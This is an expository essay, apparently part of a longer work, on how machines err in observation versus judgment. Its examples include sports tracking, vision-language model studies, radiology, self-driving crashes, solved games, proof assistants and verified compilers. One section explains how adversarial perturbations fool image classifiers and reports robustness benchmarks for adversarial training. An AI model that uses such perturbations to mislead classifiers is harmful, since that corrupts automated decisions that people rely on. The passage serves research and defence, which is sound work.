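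Better cameras would shrink the doubtful band but could not remove it. In the inspection example, there were no errors despite the noise because the noise was limited and the average reading for each part was either 0 or 2. But pitches can pass at any distance from the edge, so any instrument whose error is not exactly zero will get some of them wrong, even if its error has a strict limit.

The zone's edge is also uncertain, because it depends on the batter's height. Newsday reports that officials measure players between 10 a.m. and noon, since people become shorter later in the day. If a batter lost half an inch by an evening game, basing the zone on his height then would lower its top by about a quarter of an inch, which is more than the system's typical tracking error. The fixed measuring time settles which height counts by convention, not by revealing the true one, much as specifying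 20 °C does for the steel rod.

The league has also changed the specification of the automated strike zone. KTVU's *Robot umpires coming to MLB in 2026 under new challenge system* notes that the zone was 19 inches wide in 2022 before MLB narrowed it to the 17 inches of the plate, and that umpires in practice call a zone closer to an oval than a rectangle. A pitch half an inch off the plate would have gone from a strike to a ball, even if its path and measurement were the same.

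This affects how to count umpires' mistakes. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) gives a running count of 4,452 challenges for the season, of which 2,373 (53.3%) overturned the call. Catchers succeeded in 59.4% of their challenges and batters in 47.4%. An overturned call is a disagreement between an umpire and a tracking system on a pitch that a player thought worth challenging, so these figures don't give the overall error rate of either the umpires or the system.

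Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from a site that grades umpires, removes the difficulty by definition. It argues that if the system can overrule umpires, then its zone is the operative definition of a strike, and the site now measures umpires against that zone. This is a reasonable way to define the zone. If the definition also covered the recorded position of the ball, the system could never be wrong, but only because its readings would count as correct by definition, as the rulings of a court of final appeal do. As long as "strike" refers to where the ball went, the cameras can be wrong.

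A different kind of failure occurred at Wimbledon in July 2025, the first year in which the tournament replaced all its line judges with electronic calling. During a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, a shot by Kartal landed visibly long and the system made no call. The organisers later explained that someone had switched off the tracking on part of the court by mistake. The umpire, who did not know this, had the point replayed. The failure had nothing to do with the accuracy of the cameras. The system announces "out" when a ball is out, but is silent both when a ball is good and when the tracking is off. In Shannon's terms, a good ball and a switched-off system were adjacent inputs, because both could produce the same output. A separate signal showing that the tracking was running would have distinguished them.

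## Turning a signal into a report about the world

A machine with perfect sensors can still give a false report. The sensors deliver numbers, and the machine has to work out what scene produced them. Different scenes could often have produced the same numbers, so the machine needs assumptions that the signal doesn't contain.

### One image, many scenes

A camera projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat sensor and loses the distances, so a small disc appears the same size in the image as a disc twice as wide and twice as far away. Brightness is ambiguous too, because the light reaching the camera from a surface depends on the illumination multiplied by the share the surface reflects. Dark paint that reflects 20% of a strong light gives a pixel the same value as pale paint that reflects 80% of a light a quarter as strong.

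The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the 1860s that human vision has the same problem. In his *Treatise on Physiological Optics*, he proposed that we perceive whatever objects would normally produce the current pattern of stimulation in our eyes. He called this unconscious inference because it resembles drawing a conclusion from evidence, but we neither notice nor control it. For example, an illusion usually persists even when we know it is one.

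Vision scientists now often express the idea with Bayes' theorem. If S is a scene and I is an image, then

P(S | I) = P(I | S) × P(S) / P(I).

P(I | S) is the probability that the scene S would produce the image I, which follows from optics. P(S), the prior, is the probability of the scene before anyone has seen the image. If two scenes are equally likely to produce the image, which one is more probable given the image depends only on their priors.

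Suppose a factory camera photographs metal parts with shallow round marks, half of which are dents and half bumps. A dent lit from above is dark along its top edge and bright along its bottom edge, because its lower slope faces the light. A bump lit from below has the same shading. If the light comes from above in 95% of photographs, a mark with a dark top edge has a 95% chance of being a dent. "Dent" is the best answer, and the 5% chance that it is wrong is the Bayes error for this kind of image.

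People also assume that light comes from above, so photographs of craters often look like domes when turned upside down. The assumption is sound, since the sun and most lamps are above us. But if a technician puts the lamp under the bench for one shift, the factory's program will report every dent as a bump and every bump as a dent, even though the camera is working perfectly. The 95% figure may still be right for the year as a whole. One photograph under a lamp in a known position would expose the error, whereas more photographs under the same lamp would repeat it.

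### Images built to be misread

Some false reports occur even when the input is unambiguous. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people see no change, but a classifier (a program that assigns inputs to categories) gives a different answer. If people can still name the object in an altered image, the image contains enough information to identify it. The mistake is therefore not part of the Bayes error, and a better interpreter would avoid it.

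A simple classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each number in an image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cracked" if the total is above zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which in this example run from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each number by 4/255, or about 0.016, can raise those with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, which moves the total by about 24. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.06, so an engineer who tests the classifier with random noise could conclude that it is very stable. Deep networks are not linear like this, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) argues that they behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply.

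The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models trained this way with ordinary models. One test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The most robust model classified 93.6% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but only 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary model scored 99.5% on unaltered photographs, so the defence also somewhat reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking.

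On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, the 30 robust models averaged 73.12% on unaltered images and 46.69% under attack, even though the attacker could change each value by only 4 steps. Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, but its CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024. The scores under attack may also be too high, since a stronger attack might succeed on images where these four failed.

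A model can resist small changes to its input and still categorize things differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten judging each picture. The classifiers matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8%.

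The design partly determines this result. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with any given participant, and the average for the four has to be about 50%. The more informative findings are that no classifier did clearly better than the rest and that people largely agreed with one another. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models matched participants 67.3% of the time, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures are computer-generated and have no true label, so human opinion is the only standard available.

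### Whether observation already contains judgment

If every report relies on assumptions, it is harder to tell where observation ends and judgment begins. Kant would have counted the report itself as a judgment, and the American philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson went further in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined Tycho Brahe, who believed that the sun moves around the earth, watching the dawn with Johannes Kepler, who believed that the earth moves around the sun. The same light reaches both astronomers' eyes, but Hanson held that in an important sense they see different things. Tycho sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Hanson therefore called observation "theory-laden", and if he was right, a false theory can distort the observations that ought to correct it.

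The inspection machine could have this problem if its software uses the drawing to identify the source of an echo. It may then mistake a crack's faint echo for that of a drilled hole because the drawing shows a hole there. The machine could also count the drawing twice. If the drawing makes a hole nine times as likely as a crack, and both the observation and judgment stages apply that factor, the machine will treat a hole as 81 times as likely.

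The philosopher Susanna Siegel argues in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017) that an experience can itself be rational or irrational. In her best-known example, Jill fears that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, her fear makes his neutral face look angry, and she takes this as confirmation. Siegel holds that the experience gives Jill less reason to believe that Jack is angry, because it comes from her fear. On the traditional view, Jill can be faulted only for what she concludes from the experience. For Siegel, observation can involve procedural errors as well as false reports, so Jill's perception would be badly founded even if Jack happened to be angry.

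Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, defended a distinction between observation and judgment in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and *Observation Reconsidered* (1984). He agreed that perception involves inference but argued that perceptual systems are "informationally encapsulated", meaning that they cannot draw on everything the perceiver believes. His main evidence was the persistence of illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Someone who has just measured the lines still sees one as longer. If so, scientists with rival theories can share observations, because their theories do not affect the perceptual systems that produce them.

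Encapsulation prevents some errors and causes others. An encapsulated program would keep reporting dents as bumps after the technician had entered the lamp's new position in the factory database, because it cannot read the database. A program with access could correct itself, but a wrong entry could also mislead it.

The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed the evidence in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) and concluded that no study had convincingly shown that beliefs or wishes change what people perceive. They argued that many experiments had measured participants' judgments rather than their perceptions. In one experiment, people who had recalled an unethical deed rated the room as darker on a numbered scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with a scale made of grey patches. If recalling the deed had made everything look darker, the patches would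 have looked darker too, and the effect should have cancelled out. The effect remained, so it probably arose in how people answered.

This weakens the evidence that cases like Jill's occur, but Siegel's claim is partly conditional. If fear did shape an experience in this way, the experience would be a poor reason for belief. With a machine, engineers can often settle the empirical question by checking which data the interpreting software can read. They can also decide whether to include the drawing in those data.

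### Reporting only the reading

A cautious designer might try to avoid these difficulties by having the machine report only its sensor reading, as in "my sensor reads 5.2" instead of "there is a gap 5.2 millimetres down". If the sensor places every gap one millimetre too deep and the gap is really at 4.2 millimetres, the report about the gap is false but the report about the reading is true. The report about the reading is still true if the echo came from interference and there is no gap.

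Even a machine's report of its sensor reading can be wrong. A memory fault could change 5.2 to 7.2 before the machine prints it, or the program might read the wrong sensor. If "the reading" means whatever number the machine prints, the report is correct only by definition.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars raised a deeper objection in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He imagined John, who works in a tie shop and learns that blue ties look green under its new electric lights. John stops saying "this tie is green" and starts saying "this tie looks green". Sellars argued that John still has the thought that the tie is green but no longer endorses it, and that he couldn't understand "looks green" unless he already understood "is green" and knew something about the conditions in which people can tell what colour something is. Sellars therefore denied that John had moved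 to a simpler and more certain kind of fact from which he could build up his knowledge of colours.

Similarly, "my sensor reads 5.2" tells us about a part only if we know that the number represents a depth in millimetres and that the sensor usually gets depths roughly right. Sellars's argument shows that the log cannot serve as evidence about the part without such background assumptions, which may be false. It does not show that the log itself contains errors, since a machine can record its readings correctly without knowing any of this.

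If the observation stage reports only readings, all its reports may be true, but the risk of error moves to the judgment stage, which still has to choose between "cracked" and "sound". In the earlier example with one noisy reading per part, the judgment stage would still be wrong about at least 15.9% of parts, so the factory would receive as many wrong answers as before, despite recording no observation errors.

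Readings are still worth passing on because they preserve information that labels discard. A judge with the readings can also reinterpret them if someone later discovers an offset.

### Networks without a report in the middle

The inspection machine produces a sentence between observation and judgment, and someone could check that sentence by cutting the part open. Many current AI models have no such sentence. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes how InternVL, a family of openly available vision-language models, processes a picture. The model cuts the picture into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels. A vision encoder turns each tile into 256 "visual tokens", which are lists of numbers, and these enter a language model together with the user's question. InternVL3's developers trained the encoder and the language model jointly.

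Nobody has assigned a meaning to any particular token, so at that point there is no report that could be true or false. Fodor's criterion gives a mixed result. The encoder processes the tiles without access to the question, so it is encapsulated while the model is answering. But during joint training, the developers adjusted the encoder based on the whole model's performance, so what the language model had learned could shape it. The philosopher Paul Churchland raised a similar objection to Fodor, arguing that long training may change how things look to people even if a passing belief can't. The boundary is even harder to place in Qwen3-VL, another open model, because features from several depths of the encoder feed into matching layers of the language model.

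Joint training can also mask faults. If the encoder consistently confuses two shapes, the language model may learn to correct for this, and replacing the encoder with a more accurate one could then make the answers worse.

Researchers can train a small additional program to recover facts from the tokens, such as how many circles a picture contains. If it succeeds, the tokens contain the information, but the model may not be using it. Researchers can also give the model a description they know to be true and see whether its answers improve. This test in effect counts an error as one of observation if a true description would have removed it, so the count depends on what the description contains.

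### Three attempts to separate perception from reasoning

In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) used descriptions in this way. They gave five vision-language models physics and geometry problems in several forms, including the question alone, the question with its diagram, and the question with a human-written description in place of the diagram. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the five models.

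| Problems | Question alone | With diagram | With human description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K (school geometry) | 13.1 | 46.9 | 73.2 |
| OlympiadBench (competition geometry) | 28.9 | 32.1 | 32.4 |
| PhysReason (physics) | 28.6 | 28.7 | 39.0 |
| PhysUniBench (physics) | 33.9 | 35.4 | 37.4 |
| SeePhys (physics) | 22.9 | 26.9 | 31.6 |

On Geometry3K, replacing the diagram with a human description removed about half of the errors. The weaker models gained most. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 71.0% for Google's Gemma-3 27B, and from 76.7% to 84.7% for Gemini-2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models. In physics, the models still failed 61% to 68% of the problems even with a human description, so misreading the diagram alone did not cause most of their failures.

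Diagrams sometimes seemed to hurt performance. When given the diagram as well as the text, Qwen2.5-VL 72B failed 46.1% of the PhysUniBench problems it had solved from the text alone. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem by luck will often fail it on a second attempt.

The human descriptions that Jaiswal and colleagues treat as perfect perception may contain part of the reasoning, because their template calls for the relevant theorems and a step-by-step breakdown as well as shapes and values. They may also leave out something useful. On OlympiadBench, Gemini-2.5 Flash scored 53.3% with the diagrams, 67.1% with its own descriptions and only 49.3% with the human ones. The experiment also covered only five models and used an older model, GPT-4V, to mark the answers, although its marks agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

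In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined abstract puzzles. Each puzzle in Mini-ARC, one of their three test sets, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then apply it to a new grid. In the one-stage version, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the whole puzzle as images. In the two-stage version, it first described each image separately, so the descriptions could not reveal the rule, and then tried to solve the puzzle with the help of these descriptions. GPT-4o solved 8.05% of the puzzles in the one-stage version and 20.13% in the two-stage version.

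The researchers then read the model's written reasoning on 50 puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that had gone wrong.

| Earliest faulty step | One-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the example grids | 38 | 22 |
| Finding the rule | 4 | 9 |
| Perceiving the new grid | 1 | 2 |
| Applying the rule | 1 | 4 |
| All errors | 44 | 37 |

Misperceived examples account for 86.4% of the errors in the one-stage version and 59.5% in the two-stage version. Including misperceived new grids raises these shares to 88.6% and 64.9%. But attributing each error to the earliest faulty step biases the count towards perception, because when a model misperceives the examples, its ability to find the rule goes untested. The two-stage version had 15 fewer perception errors but 8 more reasoning errors, so only 7 more puzzles were answered correctly. The written reasoning may also not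 reflect how the model reached its answer, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, is now an old model.

Wang and colleagues combined two models on another set of puzzles, called ACRE. LLaVA-1.5, the weaker model, solved 22% of the puzzles by itself and 34.5% when given its own descriptions of them. With descriptions from GPT-4o, it solved 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone. Most of the gap between the two models on these puzzles therefore seems to come from perception.

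Zhao and colleagues looked for errors that persist however large the model is and however finely it samples the image. They tested 26 InternVL and QwenVL models, with language models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on four sets of questions about high-resolution images. To the results they fitted the equation

L = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β.

L is the share of questions answered wrongly, N is the size of the language model, and R is the number of visual tokens. The researchers estimated the other quantities from the data. As N and R grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave e∞, the error floor.

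The average floor was 0.073 for perception questions and 0.155 for reasoning questions, but the median for both was 0.001, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. The averages differed because a minority of fits gave high floors. The floor was at least 0.20 in 5 of the 25 perception fits and 5 of the 15 reasoning fits.

A floor of this kind is an extrapolation to models of unlimited size, based on open models of at most 72 billion parameters. It applies only to these designs, so it differs from the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any possible judge could achieve. Mistakes in the answer key could also raise the floor, because even a perfect model would be marked wrong on those questions.

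These percentages are not comparable across the three experiments, because each separates perception from reasoning differently. Jaiswal and colleagues count recognising the principles that a diagram depicts as perception. Wang and colleagues restrict perception to what a single image shows and count any comparison between images as reasoning. Zhao and colleagues use the labels that came with the questions, which describe the kind of question, not the stage at which a model failed. For example, a model can fail a "reasoning" question about which of two cars is closer because it did not detect one of the cars.

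The choice of labels can even reverse the result. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the questions by the skill they required, recognising attributes, which most people would call perception, had the highest average floor, at 0.432, while reasoning about a scene had a floor of 0.228.

### Missed and misread findings in radiology

Radiologists have long divided their errors in a similar way. A missed finding is an abnormality that the radiologist did not report, though it is visible on the scan in hindsight. A misread finding is one the radiologist noticed but interpreted wrongly, perhaps taking a tumour for a scar. Bruno, Walker and Abujudeh, in *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015), put missed findings at 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors.

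In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody ran a small experiment to test whether radiologists miss lung nodules because they fail to see them. They tracked radiologists' eyes during searches of chest X-rays. In about 30% of the misses, the radiologist never looked near the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it too briefly to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked at it long enough to have considered it but did not report it. Hospital records would count all of these as missed findings, although nearly half were probably errors in the decision.

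AI support can help radiologists miss fewer cancers, but the number they find doesn't show whether it improved their observation or their judgment. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists working with AI found 338 cancers among about 53,000 women, compared with 262 in a similarly sized group that had standard screening (Hernström et al., 2025). The software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on those with high scores. The marks may have drawn radiologists' eyes to places they would have skipped, and the scores may have made them take a doubtful shadow more seriously.

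### Two failures on the road

A fatal crash shows how changing interpretations of an object can make a prediction fail even when the sensors detect the object in time. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle fitted with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

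According to Fortune (2019), the vehicle's radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. It then changed its classification several times. The newsletter article *Blind Spot* explains that this mattered because the system restarted its tracking with each new classification. Estimating speed requires at least two positions and the time between them. If someone is 10 metres to the left and, a second later, 8.6 metres to the left, she is approaching at 1.4 metres per second. A system that discards the first position when it changes "vehicle" to "bicycle" has only one position left and cannot calculate a speed.

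At 1.5 seconds before impact, the self-driving Uber SUV's system planned to steer around the pedestrian, whom it had classified as a stationary obstacle. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the SUV's path only at 1.2 seconds, when it was too late to brake safely, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

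The changing labels were errors of observation, and the wrong prediction of her path was an error of judgment. But much of the failure came from how the system connected the two, because it discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed. If the system had kept them, it could have estimated her speed without classifying her correctly.

The two stages are easier to tell apart in a more recent case. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings about a driverless Waymo car in Texas. On 12 January 2026, the car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

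The human worker's answer was false, but driving on would have been the right decision if it had been true. The car also had its own cameras, and a more cautious system might have stayed where it was if their images conflicted with the worker's answer. The preliminary findings do not establish whether the car's software had detected the signals.

According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said its software fix to stop its cars from passing school buses was fully deployed by 17 November 2025, about two months before the Texas incident. The US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after it was deployed. Better recognition of buses would not prevent an incident like the one in Texas if the car still acted on a remote worker's wrong answer.

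## Judging by exact rules

Observation is hardly a problem in chess or checkers, because the program receives the position as exact data and the opponent has no hidden pieces. Nothing depends on chance either, so a bad move is an error of judgment. For some games, programmers have ruled out these errors too by working out the result of every position that can come up when the program plays.

### Games with a complete table of answers

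Every position in such a game has a value, which is the result for the player to move (a win, loss or draw) if both sides play perfectly. A move is an error if it worsens the value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw. Most programs can only estimate values in the middle of a game, because there are too many continuations to follow to the end. Near the end, they can look up exact values in a table. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the chess program Deep Blue had a database of five-piece endings and some six-piece endings.

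Programmers build these tables backwards from the end of the game, a method called retrograde analysis. For the chess ending of king and queen against king, the program works as follows:

1. It lists every legal position, once with each side to move. If it ignores rotations and mirror images, there are at most 37,200 arrangements of the three pieces.
2. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
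3. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. It marks a position as lost if the player to move has at least one legal move and every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a full pass changes nothing.

The positions still unmarked are draws. No move from an unmarked position leads to a position lost for the opponent, or step 3 would have marked it. Unless the position is stalemate, at least one move leads to another drawn position, or step 4 would have marked it. Each player can therefore keep avoiding a loss indefinitely. If the lone king captures the queen, only two kings remain, so the program must build the tables for fewer pieces first. Chess tables now cover about 424 trillion positions with seven pieces, and the longest forced mate in them takes 549 moves.

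Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta used such tables to solve checkers, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw (*Checkers is solved*, 2007). The game starts with 24 pieces and has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Their tables cover all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, which is only about one position in 13 million. For the rest of the game, their programs searched forward from the start until they reached positions in the tables. To prove that a player can always draw, the search has to consider every reply by the opponent but needs only one adequate move for that player in each position, so it can skip most of the possible positions.

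The researchers call this a weak solution because it provides a strategy from the start of the game but not the value of every position. A strong solution provides both. If the calculations are right, their program is infallible about positions that arise when it has followed its own strategy from the first move. Given some other position with 15 pieces, it may have to estimate. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) announced a similar result for Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions and is also a draw.

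A program can play without error in this sense and still miss chances to beat a fallible opponent. Nine Men's Morris, another solved game, is a draw with perfect play. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) reports that opponents find it surprisingly easy to draw against a program that has only the strong solution. The table treats all drawing moves as equally correct, so the program does not favor those that set the opponent a difficult problem. The paper adds a ranking of draws so that the program can favor such moves, but the ranking relies on estimates.

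The tables also have to be right. Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* quotes Schaeffer, whose team built the program Chinook, as saying, "There is no error in the Chinook result". The team had been less certain a few years earlier. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, reports that in 2001 two other programmers, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice, independently calculated the tables for up to eight pieces. Their results differed from Chinook's, and Chinook's tables turned out to have a few thousand wrong positions, even though they had passed all of the team's verification tests.

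The tests checked whether each position's value was consistent with the values of the positions one move away. A table can pass such a test and still be wrong. Suppose the only legal move in position A leads to B, and the only legal move in B leads back to A. Both positions are draws, but if the table lists A as won for the player to move and B as lost, the two entries are consistent and pass the test. A table that also recorded the number of moves to the win would expose the error, because the number would have to fall with every move. The checkers tables record only wins, losses and draws, which saves a lot of space.

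Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether their new tables were correct and hoped someone would repeat the calculation. By 2007, others had independently verified some of the work. *Checkers is solved* also argues that an error 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the overall result, since it would have to affect the value of every position on the way back to the start. This argument supports the finding that checkers is a draw more than it supports the reliability of the program's play, because one wrong entry could still make the program lose a game that reached that position.

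### Theories that a program can decide

A table can hold only finitely many answers, but for some infinite classes of questions, logicians have found methods that always give the right answer. They call a theory decidable if a program exists that takes any sentence in the theory's language, always stops, and correctly reports whether the sentence is true.

In 1929 the Polish mathematician Mojżesz Presburger proved that the arithmetic of whole numbers is decidable if its language includes addition but not multiplication. For example, this language can express the claim that a shop selling screws in packs of three and five can fill any order for eight or more. Checking every order individually is impossible because there is no largest order. Presburger's method determines whether the claim is true in a finite number of steps by removing phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number"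 one at a time.

An example from school algebra shows how this works. The statement "there is a real number x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when

b² − 4c ≥ 0.

The second statement no longer mentions x. If b is 3 and c is 2, it becomes 1 ≥ 0, which anyone can check. Alfred Tarski, a Polish-American logician, proved that such a replacement always exists for statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and comparison. His method, published in 1948, applies to all "real closed fields", number systems in which the same statements of this kind are true as in the real numbers. It can decide many geometric questions, such as whether two drilled holes could overlap if each may be up to half a millimetre out of place.

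The theory of whole numbers with both addition and multiplication is undecidable, as the American logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936. The real numbers are easier, even though they include the whole numbers, because Tarski's language cannot single out the whole numbers, so the difficult questions about them cannot be stated in it.

A decision method may still be too slow to use. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any program that decides Presburger's theory needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some sentences of length n, where c is a fixed positive number. At a billion steps a second, a computer takes about four seconds to perform 2^(2^5) steps and 585 years to perform 2^(2^6). Removing variables by Tarski's approach can also take doubly exponential time. Many practical questions are far easier than these worst cases, and engineers routinely use decision programs to check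 circuits and software. However, a program that must answer within an hour may not finish the proof in time.

### Confining error to a small program

Even without a fast decision method, someone may find a proof by luck or insight, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In a formal proof, every line either is an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A simple program can check each line without understanding the subject.

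Proof assistants such as Lean rely on this difference. Much of their software searches for proofs and fills in tedious steps. This software is large and surely contains some bugs, but a small core program, the kernel, rechecks every step before accepting a theorem. If a faulty search program infers "the part is cracked" from "cracked parts return an echo" and "this part returned an echo", the kernel rejects the step because no rule allows it. The fault wastes time but does not produce a false theorem. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel, and several programmers have written independent checkers for Lean proofs in case the kernel itself has a bug.

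Judging by exact rules can replace checking every position in a game. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) discusses ways to prove that a given strategy wins a chess ending from every relevant position. One is to verify a lookup table backwards from checkmate. Another is to state the rules and the strategy in a proof assistant and prove the claim there.

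The kernel cannot detect some possible errors. The axioms might contradict one another, although mathematicians have used the usual ones for a century without finding a contradiction. The hardware running the kernel could flip a bit. People might also misread the theorem, or apply it to software or machinery it does not describe.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions for a processor. Unlike most compilers, CompCert, developed in France under Xavier Leroy, has a proof that its main translation steps preserve the program's meaning. Its developers used a proof assistant to construct the proof.

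In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported the results of testing C compilers with random programs. Their generator, Csmith, wrote programs whose results the C standard determines, apart from a few details on which common compilers agree. The researchers ran each program through several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made an error. The researchers did not need to know the correct output in advance, but the method would have missed any error that all the compilers shared.

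"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of tests that found bugs in every compiler tried. The researchers reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Some bugs made the compiler crash. Others were worse, because the compiler gave no warning and produced a program that computed the wrong result.

CompCert also compiled some programs incorrectly at first. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1. This is always true, which C represents as 1, but the compiled program returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source program for translation. In response, CompCert's developers extended the proof to more of the front end.

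Two more bugs came from the formal description of the processor. CompCert sometimes generated an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The description omitted this limit, so the proof did not rule out the error. The assembler, a later program in the chain, caught the oversized numbers.

Researchers using Csmith found errors in the middle part of every other compiler they tested, but found none of these in CompCert's verified middle part. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which they could find no wrong-code errors, despite using about six years of processor time. The tests covered only a tiny share of possible C programs, so they could not show that CompCert had no such errors. The proof covers all possible C programs, but only for the parts of the compiler and the processor model it describes. Because the tests also reached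 the parts that the proof left out, the two together make a stronger case than either alone.

### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems now write proofs both as prose for mathematicians and as code for a proof checker. In February 2026, an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research problems from First Proof, a challenge set by specialists. It wrote its attempts in ordinary mathematical prose, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

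A prose proof leaves many small steps to the reader, who may pass over a false one if the author writes "clearly" before it. Language models are good at producing text that sounds like a competent mathematician's. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics whose signatories include Terence Tao and Peter Scholze. It warns that a proof can look convincing and contain an almost invisible error. Nobody knows whether such a manuscript proves its theorem until an expert has worked through it.

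In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published results on ten open problems, this time with Lean proofs. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that an AI system generated the mathematical arguments. It adds that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that they take responsibility for their correctness. The announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, says the model turned each argument into Lean code.

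If Lean accepts a proof, and the proof contains no extra axioms or placeholders for missing steps, then the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. This holds regardless of who or what wrote the proof and how good the accompanying prose is. Lean can't check whether the formal statement and its definitions express the original problem, so mathematicians still have to read them. This is usually much less work than checking the whole argument.

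Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems the model had worked on without solving. Without that number, the ten successes do not give an error rate for the model or show that it is a reliable judge of mathematical questions. The ten proofs still establish their conclusions, because a proof's validity does not depend on how many attempts failed before it.

### Questions that no program can always answer correctly

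Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program, however clever, could decide every well-defined question. The standard example, in a form that later logicians gave it, is the halting problem. The problem is to decide, given a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose someone claims to have a program H that always answers this question correctly. H takes the text of a program P and an input x, and after a finite time it prints either "stops" or "runs for ever". We can then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

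1. It asks H whether P stops when given its own text as input.
2. If H prints "stops", D enters an endless loop.
3. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.

D can be given its own text. If H prints "stops" for this case, D runs for ever, so H is wrong. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops, so H is wrong again. H can give no other answer, so it can't be the program its author claimed.

Adding the correct answer about D to H as a special case produces a new program, which has its own version of D. Every program that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many halting questions. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a table of exceptions would turn it into an error-free program, which the argument has shown cannot exist. Learning does not avoid this limit, because a trained AI model running on a computer is also a program. Tossing coins doesn't either, since an ordinary program could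 work through the possible tosses and choose the likelier answer.

The argument assumes unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory, including its processor's internal state, has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable in principle. But with just 300 bits, the number of states exceeds the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so waiting that long is useless as a test for real computers.

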